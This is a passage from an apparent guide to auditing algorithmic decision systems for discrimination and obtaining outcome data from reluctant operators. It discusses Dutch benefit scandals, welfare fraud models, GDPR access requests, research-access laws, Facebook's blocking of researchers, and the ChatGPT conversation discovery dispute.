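This openness reduced the defendants' privacy. The published files include their names and birth dates, and nobody asked their permission. ProPublica did not have to overcome any privacy objection, because Florida law had already made the records public. Leaving out the names would have been better, since other researchers didn't need them to repeat the analysis. But it would have given limited protection, because anyone could have matched the arrest dates and charges to the clerk's website.

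After the audit, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in July 2016 that judges could keep using COMPAS in sentencing, with a written warning that studies had raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders. Public records laws apply only to public bodies, so they could make the county release its scores but could not make Northpointe disclose its formula. They also don't give researchers access to a private lender's data, and many places keep criminal records closed.

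### An equality body inside the tax office

The Dutch childcare benefit scandal involved similar records, but the auditors never took them away. The tax administration had pursued parents so harshly for supposed fraud that a parliamentary inquiry in 2020 called their treatment an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned. Dozens of parents then complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that the tax administration had discriminated against them because of their foreign origin.

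The parents had little chance of proving discrimination alone. *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens' summary of its investigation, explains that the decision letters didn't mention origin. Parents who saw their files could often tell that a check had taken place, but not what had triggered it.

The Institute asked for data on everyone who received the benefit in 2014 and 2018. According to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the tax office cooperated but took about five months to provide the first set of data and about as long to provide the second. Under data protection rules, the records had to stay in the tax office's systems, so the Institute's team analysed them there.

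The Institute based its finding on simple tables of people by origin and outcome, which it built from individual records, although the case is sometimes described as an audit based only on totals. Totals supplied by the tax office might have missed which parents it had labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence, a label that disqualified them from affordable repayment terms. The office had not recorded these labels systematically, so someone had to search for them in the notes that civil servants had attached to each case.

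The Institute compared people of foreign and Dutch descent using an odds ratio. A group's odds are the number of people selected divided by the number not selected, and the ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. A ratio of 1 means the odds were the same for both groups.

| What the tax office did | Odds ratio, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected people with its risk-scoring algorithm | 8.39 | 5.74 |
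| Selected people because they received large benefits | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Investigated suspected organised fraud through childcare agencies | 16.10 | Programme ended |
| Made further checks before the final award | 1.69 | 1.19 |
| Labelled people as acting with intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| Listed people on its fraud register | 5.25 | 3.90 |

The last row is less certain because the Institute looked only at benefit recipients, not at everyone on the register. The first row concerns an algorithm that scored every application and sent those with high scores to an official for manual review, according to the full report by the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*. The office stopped using the algorithm in 2019.

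European case law gave little guidance on how large a difference had to be. The Institute imagined a population split equally between the two groups and converted each odds ratio into a share of the people selected:

share of foreign descent = odds ratio ÷ (odds ratio + 1)

An odds ratio of 3.52 corresponds to 78%, which is 28 points above an equal split. The Institute treated a shift of more than 25 points as considerable. The difference in the checks before the final award was below that threshold, but people of foreign descent were worse off in both years, and a smaller difference can count if it persists.

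The lender in the running example has an odds ratio of (280 ÷ 1,720) ÷ (800 ÷ 7,200) ≈ 1.47, which gives a share of 59%. Its 4-point gap would not be considerable by this standard. But the gap is about as large as those the Institute accepted as persistent, so an auditor making the same argument should ask for records from at least two years.

The finding created only a presumption of indirect discrimination, so in each parent's case the tax office now has to prove that it complied with equality law, for example by showing an objective justification. A presumption suits this kind of evidence, because the tables did not adjust for income or hours of childcare and did not show whether the people selected had broken any rules. In its reply to parliament, published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the government acknowledged that things had gone wrong and that it must not treat people in the same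 situation unequally.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had investigated the tax office's use of applicants' nationality in this scandal. The office should process nationality only where its public task requires it. Equinet notes that the office had illegally registered second nationalities and that one algorithm treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. Removing such data protects people from this misuse, but later auditors will then need another source of information on their origin.

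Few auditors have the Institute's standing. A university could not have started this investigation on its own authority, and an equality body can examine only the areas its law covers. Dutch authorities have since added more checks. The Institute issued a new framework for assessing risk profiling in January 2025, according to *Racisme en Discriminatie* (2025) by the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties. A letter on Officiële bekendmakingen describes a later review of how the tax administration had used nationality to select people. The government's audit service checked the method and whether the results could be traced, while the data protection authority observed. Parliament had asked for that review to cover postcodes, surnames and IP addresses as well.

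### Cooperation: the student finance agency

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, did not record students' origin. From 2012 to 2023 it used a risk profile to help decide which students to investigate for falsely claiming the larger grant paid to students living away from their parents. The profile used age, type of education and the distance between the student's and parents' addresses. In 2023, journalists reported that students accused of fraud overwhelmingly had a migration background.

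DUO then worked with Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, on a study covering more than 250,000 students. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, linked data it already held on origin to DUO's records and supplied totals by group, so DUO did not have to create a new file on its students' ethnicity. The totals showed that the process had disproportionately affected students with a non-European migration background. The government apologised in 2024 and announced that November that it would repay about €61 million to more than 10,000 students.

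The auditors also tested a tool that looks for unusual clusters of decisions without using data on origin. It picked out groups of students that reflected the known disparity. The tool could help when records cannot be linked, but its clusters only show an auditor where to investigate. Students on vocational courses who live near their parents might face more checks for reasons unrelated to origin, and the auditors needed the linked totals to establish the connection to origin.

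This case protected privacy better than the other successful ones, and the statistics office's independence makes the totals easier to trust. It depended on an agency that agreed to take part after bad publicity, just as the American tax study depended on the Treasury and the hospital algorithm study depended on a hospital. The method also works only in countries that keep population registers. Totals can show that a group faced more checks, but finding out which accusations were wrong still requires visiting students or rereading files.

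### Journalists' requests: Rotterdam, Amsterdam and Sweden

Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom in the Netherlands, has spent several years asking European welfare agencies for their fraud-detection models. Freedom of information laws let journalists make such requests without being invited to, although agencies can withhold personal data and details that might help people evade checks.

Rotterdam shared the most. The city had used a machine-learning model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients a year for investigation, and had suspended it in 2021 after criticism. Lighthouse and the magazine *Wired* obtained the model, its code and pseudonymised training data on 12,707 people the city had previously investigated. The model used 315 inputs, including caseworkers' impressions of recipients. The journalists changed the inputs and compared scores across the training data, and found in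 2023 that being a woman, having children and speaking little Dutch tended to raise a person's score.

With that much access, they could trace what drove the scores, which was not possible with the Dutch Institute's tables. The file was also highly intrusive. Removing the name from a record of 315 facts about a welfare recipient does little to hide that person from a former partner or a caseworker. Studying the file in a secure environment would have been safer.

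Amsterdam offered a different arrangement for its own experimental model, keeping the personal records and giving Lighthouse and its partners results by group. The city had adjusted the model to treat groups more equally, but when it tried the model on real applications in 2023, new disparities appeared, this time against Dutch nationals and women. It abandoned the project. This is good evidence for checking outcomes after deployment, since the adjusted model had looked fairer in tests.

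Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, refused to explain how its model worked, arguing that people could use the information to avoid detection. Lighthouse and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* went instead to the government inspectorate that oversees the agency. For an earlier review, the inspectorate had collected data on about 6,000 people whose claims for parental benefit the agency had checked in 2017. Some of these people had been chosen at random, and their checks showed how often each group made mistakes regardless of what the model predicted. In 2024 the journalists reported that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and those without a degree. The agency maintained that its system complied with the law.

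When an agency refuses to share data, an auditor should therefore find out who else holds a copy. Audit offices, inspectorates and courts often collect records for their own work, and they may have less to fear from publication. Their data can be old, though. Findings about 2017 don't show how a model behaved in 2024, and the agency can reply that it has since changed the system.

Researchers who request data from public bodies also tend to get scores without true outcomes, because agencies are more reluctant to reveal whether a welfare recipient committed fraud than how the recipient was scored.

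### Pooling people's own data

Private companies do not have to answer freedom of information requests, but under Article 15 of the GDPR they generally have to give people a copy of their own personal data, normally within a month. If enough people make requests and combine the copies, they can build a dataset without the company's consent to the study.

Uber drivers have taken this the furthest. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers get their data, used the UK's version of the right to collect British drivers' files. In 2025 Reuben Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford published an analysis of 1.5 million trips by 258 of these drivers. They found that after Uber introduced variable pricing in Britain in 2023, its average share of the fare rose from about 25% to 29%, and drivers' inflation-adjusted hourly earnings before costs fell from more than £22 to just over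 £19. Uber said it did not recognise the figures.

The drivers had to go to court for some of this information. In Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, the company argued that drivers were abusing their right of access because they and their union wanted the data for other purposes. The court rejected this argument in 2021. Drivers' files also contain information about passengers, so Dutch judges had Uber disclose passenger ratings in anonymised form to protect passengers' privacy. In 2023 an appeal court ordered Uber to reveal more about its automated decisions, and a lower court later imposed penalties of €584,000 because Uber had not fully complied.

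The study measured how pay changed over time, not how it differed between groups. An auditor comparing drivers by ethnicity would find that 1.5 million trips offer less than they seem to, because what counts is mainly the number of drivers. Suppose half of the 258 belonged to each group and average hourly pay varied between drivers with a standard deviation of £3:

margin of error = 1.96 × £3 × √(1/129 + 1/129) ≈ £0.73

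A gap of 50p an hour could easily go unnoticed. Gaps in lending are even harder to detect, because most applicants have one decision each rather than thousands. Detecting the lender's 4-point gap would take about 1,030 volunteers from each group. Refused applicants may also be keener to take part than approved ones.

Organisers can ask volunteers directly for protected attributes missing from the data. Consent also protects privacy better than any other route here, provided each person understands what their file contains. A driver's trip history, for example, reveals where they live and when they are away from home.

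*Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) uses the term "data donation" for the same practice on social media, where users give researchers copies of their platform data. Donation is currently fragmented and mostly covers past activity, because people download an archive and hand it over once. Boutopoulou proposes standard procedures, easier ways for users to have someone else request their data, and eventually a continuous feed from the platform. With a continuous feed, researchers could see an algorithm change as it happened. The feed would also expose volunteers for longer, so they would need an easy way to stop it.

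The legal basis for pooling data from people's access requests could weaken. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting organisations refuse requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. A company could try to use such a rule to refuse requests made for an audit. The existing right of access remains in force while the EU negotiates the change.

### The British power that nobody has used

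In Britain, section 125 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lets the government make regulations requiring online services to provide information for independent research into "online safety matters". The power has been fully in force since 20 August 2025, but researchers have no right to data under it until the government makes those regulations, and it does not appear to have published any by early December 2026.

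The government must first consult the communications regulator Ofcom, the Information Commissioner, services and researchers. Both Houses of Parliament must then approve the first regulations. These could set up an application procedure, fees, safeguards and penalties, and could appoint Ofcom or a new body to run the system.

The Act handles the data protection objection unusually well. The regulations cannot require processing that would break data protection law, but anyone deciding whether processing would break that law must take the new duty into account. A platform could therefore rely on the duty as its legal ground for sharing data, much as Article 40 allows in the EU. Independent research means research not done on behalf of the service, so the Act itself does not exclude charities or journalists, although the regulations could.

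The Online Safety Act limits access to research into online safety, which covers only some studies of discrimination. A study of whether a platform wrongly removes more posts by one ethnic group would probably qualify, since it concerns how the platform moderates harmful content. A study of unequal delivery of job adverts qualifies less clearly. A bank's credit model or a council's benefit system is outside the Act, because only services regulated under it have to provide information.

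Ofcom can already demand data from social media companies. *Social media giants must provide 'vast' amounts of data to Ofcom* (Hudson, 2026) reports that TikTok, X and Meta lost a High Court challenge in October 2026, the first legal test of that power, and must supply extensive figures on how they moderate harmful content. The ruling does not give researchers access to those figures, but it weakens any claim that companies cannot produce them.

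### What a British system might look like

Ofcom's *Researchers' access to information from regulated online services* sets out several options. Services could have a duty to accredit researchers and provide the data themselves, which a regulator would enforce. Alternatively, an independent intermediary could accredit researchers and then give them access, send notices to services, or keep a repository of data.

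The Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce, which the public research programme Smart Data Research UK set up, prefers to combine methods. It published an interim report, *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms* (2026), in June and the final version on 9 September. According to Gardener's summary, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (2026), the final report recommends clearer guidance on collecting public posts automatically, better procedures for data donation, and a statutory intermediary to manage accreditation and secure access.

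The intermediary matters most for outcome audits because public posts don't show what a platform hid or removed, and donated data come only from volunteers. Smart Data Research UK's *Written evidence to the House of Commons Science Innovation and Technology Committee* (2026) also proposes a secure repository for the most sensitive platform data. Boutopoulou, the final report's lead author, expects the intermediary to take time because its governance, funding and technical design are undecided. The guidance could come much sooner.

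Industry has raised privacy and security objections. *Researcher access under the Online Safety Act*, a post on the technology trade association CCIA's blog Project DisCo, warns that researchers might hold other datasets that could let them reverse pseudonymisation, and that hostile states could try to pass the vetting. It suggests starting with defined, aggregated datasets and giving companies a formal way to check that researchers use the data responsibly and don't misinterpret it.

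A secure environment would reduce the re-identification risk without limiting researchers to fixed totals. The worry about mistakes is also partly justified, as ProPublica's faulty cutoff shows. Giving a company a few weeks to comment on a draft would catch many errors. But a company with the right to decide whether findings are misleading could obstruct the publication of an audit of itself.

### Proposals in the United States

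American researchers have no federal right comparable to Article 40. Boutopoulou reports that senators from both parties have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would open social media data to researchers. Under earlier versions, the National Science Foundation would have approved projects and the Federal Trade Commission would have enforced access. Like the British power, the bill concerns platforms, so it would not have given researchers access to data on COMPAS or a welfare model.

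The Algorithmic Accountability Act would cover more of the systems that make decisions about people's lives. Congress never passed it, although Verma and colleagues describe it as enacted under President Biden. The bill would require companies to assess the impact of their own automated decisions and send summaries to the Federal Trade Commission. Researchers would learn more about which systems exist, but would not receive the records needed to check the companies' conclusions.

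State and local proposals mostly follow the same pattern. California's AB 1018, introduced in 2025, calls for developers to evaluate their systems and bring in outside auditors. New York City has enforced a narrower law since July 2023. It requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity, the aggregate figures an outside auditor would request first.

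Student investigators working with Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in the city and found published audits for only 18. The law gives employers considerable discretion to decide whether it covers their tool, so an outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or has ignored the law.

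## Answering a refusal on privacy grounds

An operator that refuses a request for outcome data, or tries to stop auditors from collecting it elsewhere, often says it is protecting the people in the records. The auditor should change the request if that is true and contest the refusal if it isn't.

### Cambridge Analytica and the order against Facebook

Facebook has reason to be cautious about researchers. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, ran a personality quiz through a Facebook app that about 270,000 people installed. The app collected data about them and their Facebook friends, who had not consented. Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. After the press exposed this in 2018, Facebook estimated that the firm might have received data on up to 87 million people, or about 320 for each person who took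 the quiz.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, settled a privacy case with Facebook in 2012. ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban* explains that the FTC later added to the resulting order under a 2019 settlement of $5 billion over Cambridge Analytica. The new terms require Facebook to supervise outside developers more closely.

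As Techdirt's *Facebook’s Threat to NYU Researchers* (2020) points out, Kogan also came from a respected university and asked people to install something for research, so Facebook's staff had reason to be nervous when other academics did the same. But Kogan's app got the friends' data from an interface that Facebook offered to developers. A browser extension that copies a volunteer's screen can reach only what that volunteer can already see. That can still include other people's posts, which makes the two disputes below difficult.

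### The Ad Observatory

New York University's engineering school launched the Ad Observatory in September 2020 to study political advertising on Facebook. By late October it had recruited more than 6,500 volunteers, according to Fox Business' *Facebook seeks shutdown of NYU research into political ad targeting* (2020). The volunteers installed an extension, Ad Observer, that copied the adverts Facebook showed them and the "Why am I seeing this ad?" text, which gives some of the reasons a user was shown an advert. Facebook's public archive of political adverts did not then include this targeting information, so the copies helped outsiders see whom campaigns were trying to reach.

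Facebook objected before the launch, sent a formal letter on 16 October giving the team 45 days to stop, and disabled the researchers' accounts in August 2021. The team also lost access to Facebook's own research tools.

Clark (2021) set out Facebook's case in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*. He wrote that the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and collected usernames, links to profiles and some information that was not public. He added that it gathered data about people who had neither installed it nor consented, and that the team had put data in a public archive, which was offline by the time he wrote. Facebook had offered the researchers another dataset, on the targeting of adverts in the 2020 election, which Clark called more comprehensive, but they declined it.

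The researchers disputed most of this. They told Ingram (2021), in *Facebook shuts down research, blames user privacy rules*, that they took every precaution against collecting names, user ID numbers and friend lists, and that the volunteers had installed the extension willingly. One of them, Damon McCoy, said the "users" who had not consented were advertisers who had agreed to make their adverts public, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. *FTC Pushes Back Against Facebook's Removal of NYC Ad Observatory* (Geek News Central, 2021) reports that Mozilla found the extension did not collect personal posts or information about friends.

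The two accounts are compatible if the "usernames" and "profiles" Clark mentioned belonged to advertisers. On that reading, Facebook was mostly protecting political campaigns' targeting choices, which are closer to trade secrets than to private life.

The alternative dataset was also less complete than it sounded. It covered only the three months before the election and left out adverts with fewer than 100 views, so researchers could not use it to study what campaigns did in 2021 or how they reached very small audiences. Facebook would also have supplied the data itself, as it did with the links dataset, which was found a month after the shutdown to be missing American users.

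Clark had written that Facebook acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order". Samuel Levine, acting director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, answered in a public letter to Mark Zuckerberg on 5 August. He called the suggestion that the order required the shutdown "inaccurate", and noted that Facebook had since acknowledged this. The order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Levine added that he hoped the company was not using privacy as a pretext. According to ITPro, Facebook's corrected position was that the researchers had broken the company's own privacy terms, written in response to the order.

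Levine's letter removed Facebook's legal excuse but did not require the company to restore anyone's access. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Researchers, Knight Institute Call on Facebook to Reinstate Researchers’ Accounts* could only urge it to do so.

### AlgorithmWatch's study of Instagram

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin, used a similar method to study how Instagram chooses the posts in a user's feed. From March 2020, about 1,500 volunteers installed a browser add-on that copied their feeds and sent them to a database. Early results suggested that posts showing women in underwear or swimwear were 54% more likely to appear than other posts by the same accounts, and posts showing bare-chested men 28% more likely. If so, women who depended on Instagram for customers were under more pressure to undress than men. Facebook, which owns Instagram, denied this and said the research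 was flawed.

In May 2021 Facebook asked AlgorithmWatch for a meeting. According to AlgorithmWatch, the company said that the project broke its ban on automated data collection, and that it would move to "more formal engagement" if the matter was not resolved. Facebook also argued that the project violated the GDPR, because volunteers' feeds contained pictures from people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that volunteers were only sharing what Instagram had shown them, and that its published code deleted other people's data as soon as it reached the server.

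AlgorithmWatch's reply understates the GDPR objection. Receiving a stranger's photograph counts as processing personal data even if it is deleted a moment later, so the group needed a legal basis. It probably had one in legitimate interest, given how briefly it held the data and how little it kept. But its legal position would have been stronger if the add-on had removed the pictures in the volunteer's browser and sent only a description, such as "woman, swimwear".

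Nobody ruled on the question. On 13 July 2021 AlgorithmWatch ended the project and deleted its data, although its media partners kept anonymised versions. It said an organisation of its size could not risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars. Facebook told the Daily Caller News Foundation that it had not threatened to sue and had repeatedly looked for a way to continue the project while protecting users. Both statements can be true, because a small organisation can see the risk of an expensive court case in the phrase "formal engagement" without an explicit threat.

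### What protects a researcher acting in good faith

The law gave both teams little protection. American researchers have had less to fear from criminal law since the 2020 case *Sandvig v. Barr*, in which academics wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fake profiles, which the sites' terms forbade. A federal court in Washington held that breaking those terms would not by itself be a crime under the computer fraud statute. But a company can still close researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract. Earlier versions of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would have shielded good-faith researchers from such suits, but the act has not passed.

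How the data is collected also matters. Sellars (2020), in *Facebook's threat to the NYU Ad Observatory*, objected to Facebook's use of the word "scraping" for what he considered an ethical form of data collection. Each Ad Observer volunteer chose to share a copy of what they saw, whereas a scraper harvests pages without asking anyone. Facebook's terms did not distinguish between the two.

In the EU, the Digital Services Act's right to public data would now help researchers obtain a politician's public posts. The right less clearly covers a volunteer's personalised feed, which nobody else can see, so a project like AlgorithmWatch's might still depend on the volunteers' rights to their own data.

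### Pretext and honest caution

The legal scholar Van Loo (2022) argues in *Privacy Pretexts* that companies increasingly use privacy to avoid competition and accountability. In his examples, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet keep information from competitors in the name of privacy, and financial institutions under investigation have told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that they must withhold files to protect their customers. He writes that privacy law is supposed to protect individuals from institutions, but companies use these arguments to shut out regulators and other "data allies" who need personal data to help those individuals.

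Van Loo grants that such claims contain "an element of truth", and operators do take a legal risk when they share records. If the records leak, the operator can face fines, lawsuits and years of supervision. Facebook paid $5 billion after an academic misused data obtained through Facebook's own interface. Since there is usually no penalty for refusing an audit, a company lawyer who cares only about avoiding liability would refuse most requests, even if the system were perfectly fair.

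The privacy argument for refusal is stronger when the data includes third parties. A volunteer can consent to sharing their own feed, but not on behalf of a cousin whose hospital photograph appears in it. Extensions also update automatically, so a review of the current version doesn't show what later versions will collect. Tech Policy Press' *Facebook, NYU, and the “risks” of public interest research* takes this risk seriously, but concludes that Facebook also considered how the research might affect its reputation and finances.

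An auditor can rarely prove why a company refused, and doesn't have to. A company may have a sound privacy objection even if it dislikes being audited, or may misread the law in good faith. It is more useful to examine the objection itself, as an American court did with OpenAI's.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, partly because they say ChatGPT reproduces their articles. In May 2024 they asked for conversations related to their content. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of conversations in compressed storage and cannot search the text without decompressing it, so the two sides negotiated over a sample. The publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI would remove identifying details with its own software.

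The sides then disagreed about who would search the sample. OpenAI offered to run the search terms itself and hand over only the matches. The publishers estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were likely to match, or 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million. OpenAI (2025) argued that the rest were irrelevant and deeply personal, since people use ChatGPT to write intimate letters and ask about their immigration status. It also argued that removing names is not enough to protect users' privacy. In 2006 AOL released the searches of 650,000 unnamed users, and two Times reporters identified one of them from her searches.

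Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample in November 2025. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) shows that she then extended the order to a second group of plaintiffs, who were bringing a class action. On 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes the reasoning:

- **Privacy.** Wang accepted that users' privacy interests were sincere but found three safeguards sufficient together: the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting what the parties could do with the data.
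- **Relevance.** Conversations that don't reproduce an article could still matter to OpenAI's defence of fair use, which depends on how people use ChatGPT generally.
- **Alternatives.** OpenAI had cited no authority that required a court to choose the least burdensome form of disclosure.
- **Precedent.** OpenAI relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, in which an appeal court blocked the release of thousands of irrelevant wiretapped calls. Stein replied that the callers had been recorded secretly and perhaps illegally, whereas ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily.

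Stein was reviewing the order only for clear error or a mistake of law, so he did not have to decide whether it was the best way to protect users. Another judge in the same district had ruled differently in a 2021 case about the weight-loss company Noom. She ordered only a keyword search of users' chats with its automated coach, because the remaining chats were irrelevant to the claim.

The point about relevance matters most to an outcome audit. Suppose the lender in the running example offered only its refusals. The auditor would see 800 from group A and 280 from group B, but could not calculate either group's refusal rate without the approvals. Filtering also lets the operator choose which records the auditor sees. Data Privacy and Security Insider notes that the other side may then be unable to check that the results are complete or to test a different explanation.

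### What happened to the safeguards

Removing identifying details caused its own dispute. Ten days after Stein's ruling, Wang called the extent of OpenAI's redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them and remove less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*). An auditor who lets the operator anonymise the file should therefore agree in advance on what the operator will remove, and ask for a small test extract before the full one.

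In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of conversations, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) reports that this time she told the two sides to agree on a protocol for removing identifying details. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these conversations dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text. The newer sample therefore could not have replaced them.

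The publishers allege that OpenAI had assembled the larger set before they sued and had used it internally to look for copyright problems (Сизов, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, 2026). ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports that in July the publishers asked the court to penalise the company for obstruction. If the allegation is right, OpenAI had already done part of the task it described as burdensome. An auditor should ask early what the operator has already extracted for internal tests.

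The users had no part in the dispute, and Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) complained that nobody had asked or notified them. OpenAI argued on their behalf, but its interests differed from theirs because it was also trying to win a lawsuit. A judge in such a case could appoint someone independent to speak for the users, and a research ethics board can do something similar in an audit.

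### Why a litigant can get what a researcher can't

The publishers obtained the conversations because they had a legal claim and the conversations could help decide it. Under American civil procedure, each party has a right to evidence that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. A researcher who wants to know whether ChatGPT answers women and men equally well has no legal claim, so no judge can weigh the request.

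The researcher also cannot use the publishers' copy, because the protective order limits what the parties may do with it. Wang allowed disclosure partly because of that restriction. A researcher intends to publish, which calls for a different safeguard, such as a check that the published totals identify nobody.

People who believe a system discriminated against them can sue and ask for outcome data, which an auditor can analyse as their expert witness. But a court will normally dismiss a case that starts without plausible facts, and the best facts are in records the claimants don't yet have. Paired tests or published totals may be enough to avoid dismissal. Even then, the wait can be long. The publishers made their request 20 months before Stein's ruling, and in November 2026 the parties were still waiting for a decision on summary judgment, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US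 government included, against New York Times* (2026).

European courts generally order less disclosure, but the GDPR does not prevent them from ordering it. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a national court must take account of the interests of the people named in a document when deciding whether to order its production, and can consider measures such as pseudonymisation.

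Outside court, an auditor can cite the ChatGPT order as a comparison, though it gives the auditor no right to a lender's data. In that order, an American judge accepted de-identification, a limited sample and binding confidentiality as safeguards for 20 million free-text conversations. A lender asked for 2,060 rows with four columns and no names would struggle to explain why the same safeguards are inadequate.

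### Five questions for any refusal

An auditor who receives a refusal should ask the operator for written answers to five questions. Both blocked audits show how the answers can differ:

| Question | Ad Observatory | AlgorithmWatch |
|---|---|---|
| Which law does the operator cite? | The FTC order, and later only its own terms | The GDPR, along with its own terms |
| Does that law forbid access, or merely permit a refusal? | It allowed exceptions for good-faith research | It allows research that has a legal ground and safeguards |
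| Whose data is at risk? | Mainly advertisers, on the researchers' account | People whose posts appeared in volunteers' feeds |
| Did the operator offer a less revealing form of access? | Yes, but with a shorter period and no small adverts | Facebook says it looked for one, but AlgorithmWatch describes no usable offer |
| Does the operator share the same data commercially? | Advertisers get reports on their own adverts, not a record of what each user saw | No sign that it sold users' feeds |

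Facebook's refusal of the Ad Observatory fails on the first two questions, because the law it named did not require the shutdown. Mozilla's findings favour the researchers on the third question too. Only the worry about updates remains. Without closing anyone's accounts, Facebook could reasonably have insisted that an independent reviewer approve each new version of the extension, and that the team remove any ordinary user's name before publishing an advert.

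AlgorithmWatch's case is a closer call, because Facebook cited a law that did apply and the people in the feeds had not consented. That justified asking the group to filter the data in the browser and document its legal basis, but not ending the study. A data protection authority or a court, not the company under study, should have decided whether the processing was lawful.

The fourth question needs care because a poor alternative can be worse than none. Zaccour and colleagues warn that an organisation can claim credit for cooperating while releasing data too poor to reveal the disparity. The auditor should check any offer against the sample size and fields in the original request.

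The fifth question made little difference to the two blocked audits but can decide other cases. Bruns reports Katrin Weller's observation that platforms called their data too sensitive for researchers while regularly selling it to customers. Many lenders send records of individual borrowers to credit reference agencies every month. OpenAI has reportedly hired hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations, some of which contain personal information (Ferreira, 2026, *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*).

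Commercial sharing shows that the operator considers some form of outside access safe enough. It doesn't prove that a refusal is dishonest, because a contractor works under the operator's instructions and cannot publish what it finds, and a credit agency has its own legal duties. The auditor can ask for the terms the contractors work under, and offer to accept the same confidentiality rules for individual records while keeping the right to publish totals.

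Some refusals meet every part of the test. A European employer is not allowed to share individual ethnicity records collected under Article 4a of the AI Act, and a chatbot company is right to withhold complete conversations when counts would answer the auditor's question. In such cases, the auditor should accept totals or propose remote execution.

If the operator and the auditor disagree about what a law requires, the auditor can ask the authority that enforces it. The FTC disputed Facebook's account of the FTC order two days after Facebook gave it. A data protection authority will rarely respond that quickly, but if it says even in general terms that the law permits this kind of research, the operator has to defend the refusal as its own choice.
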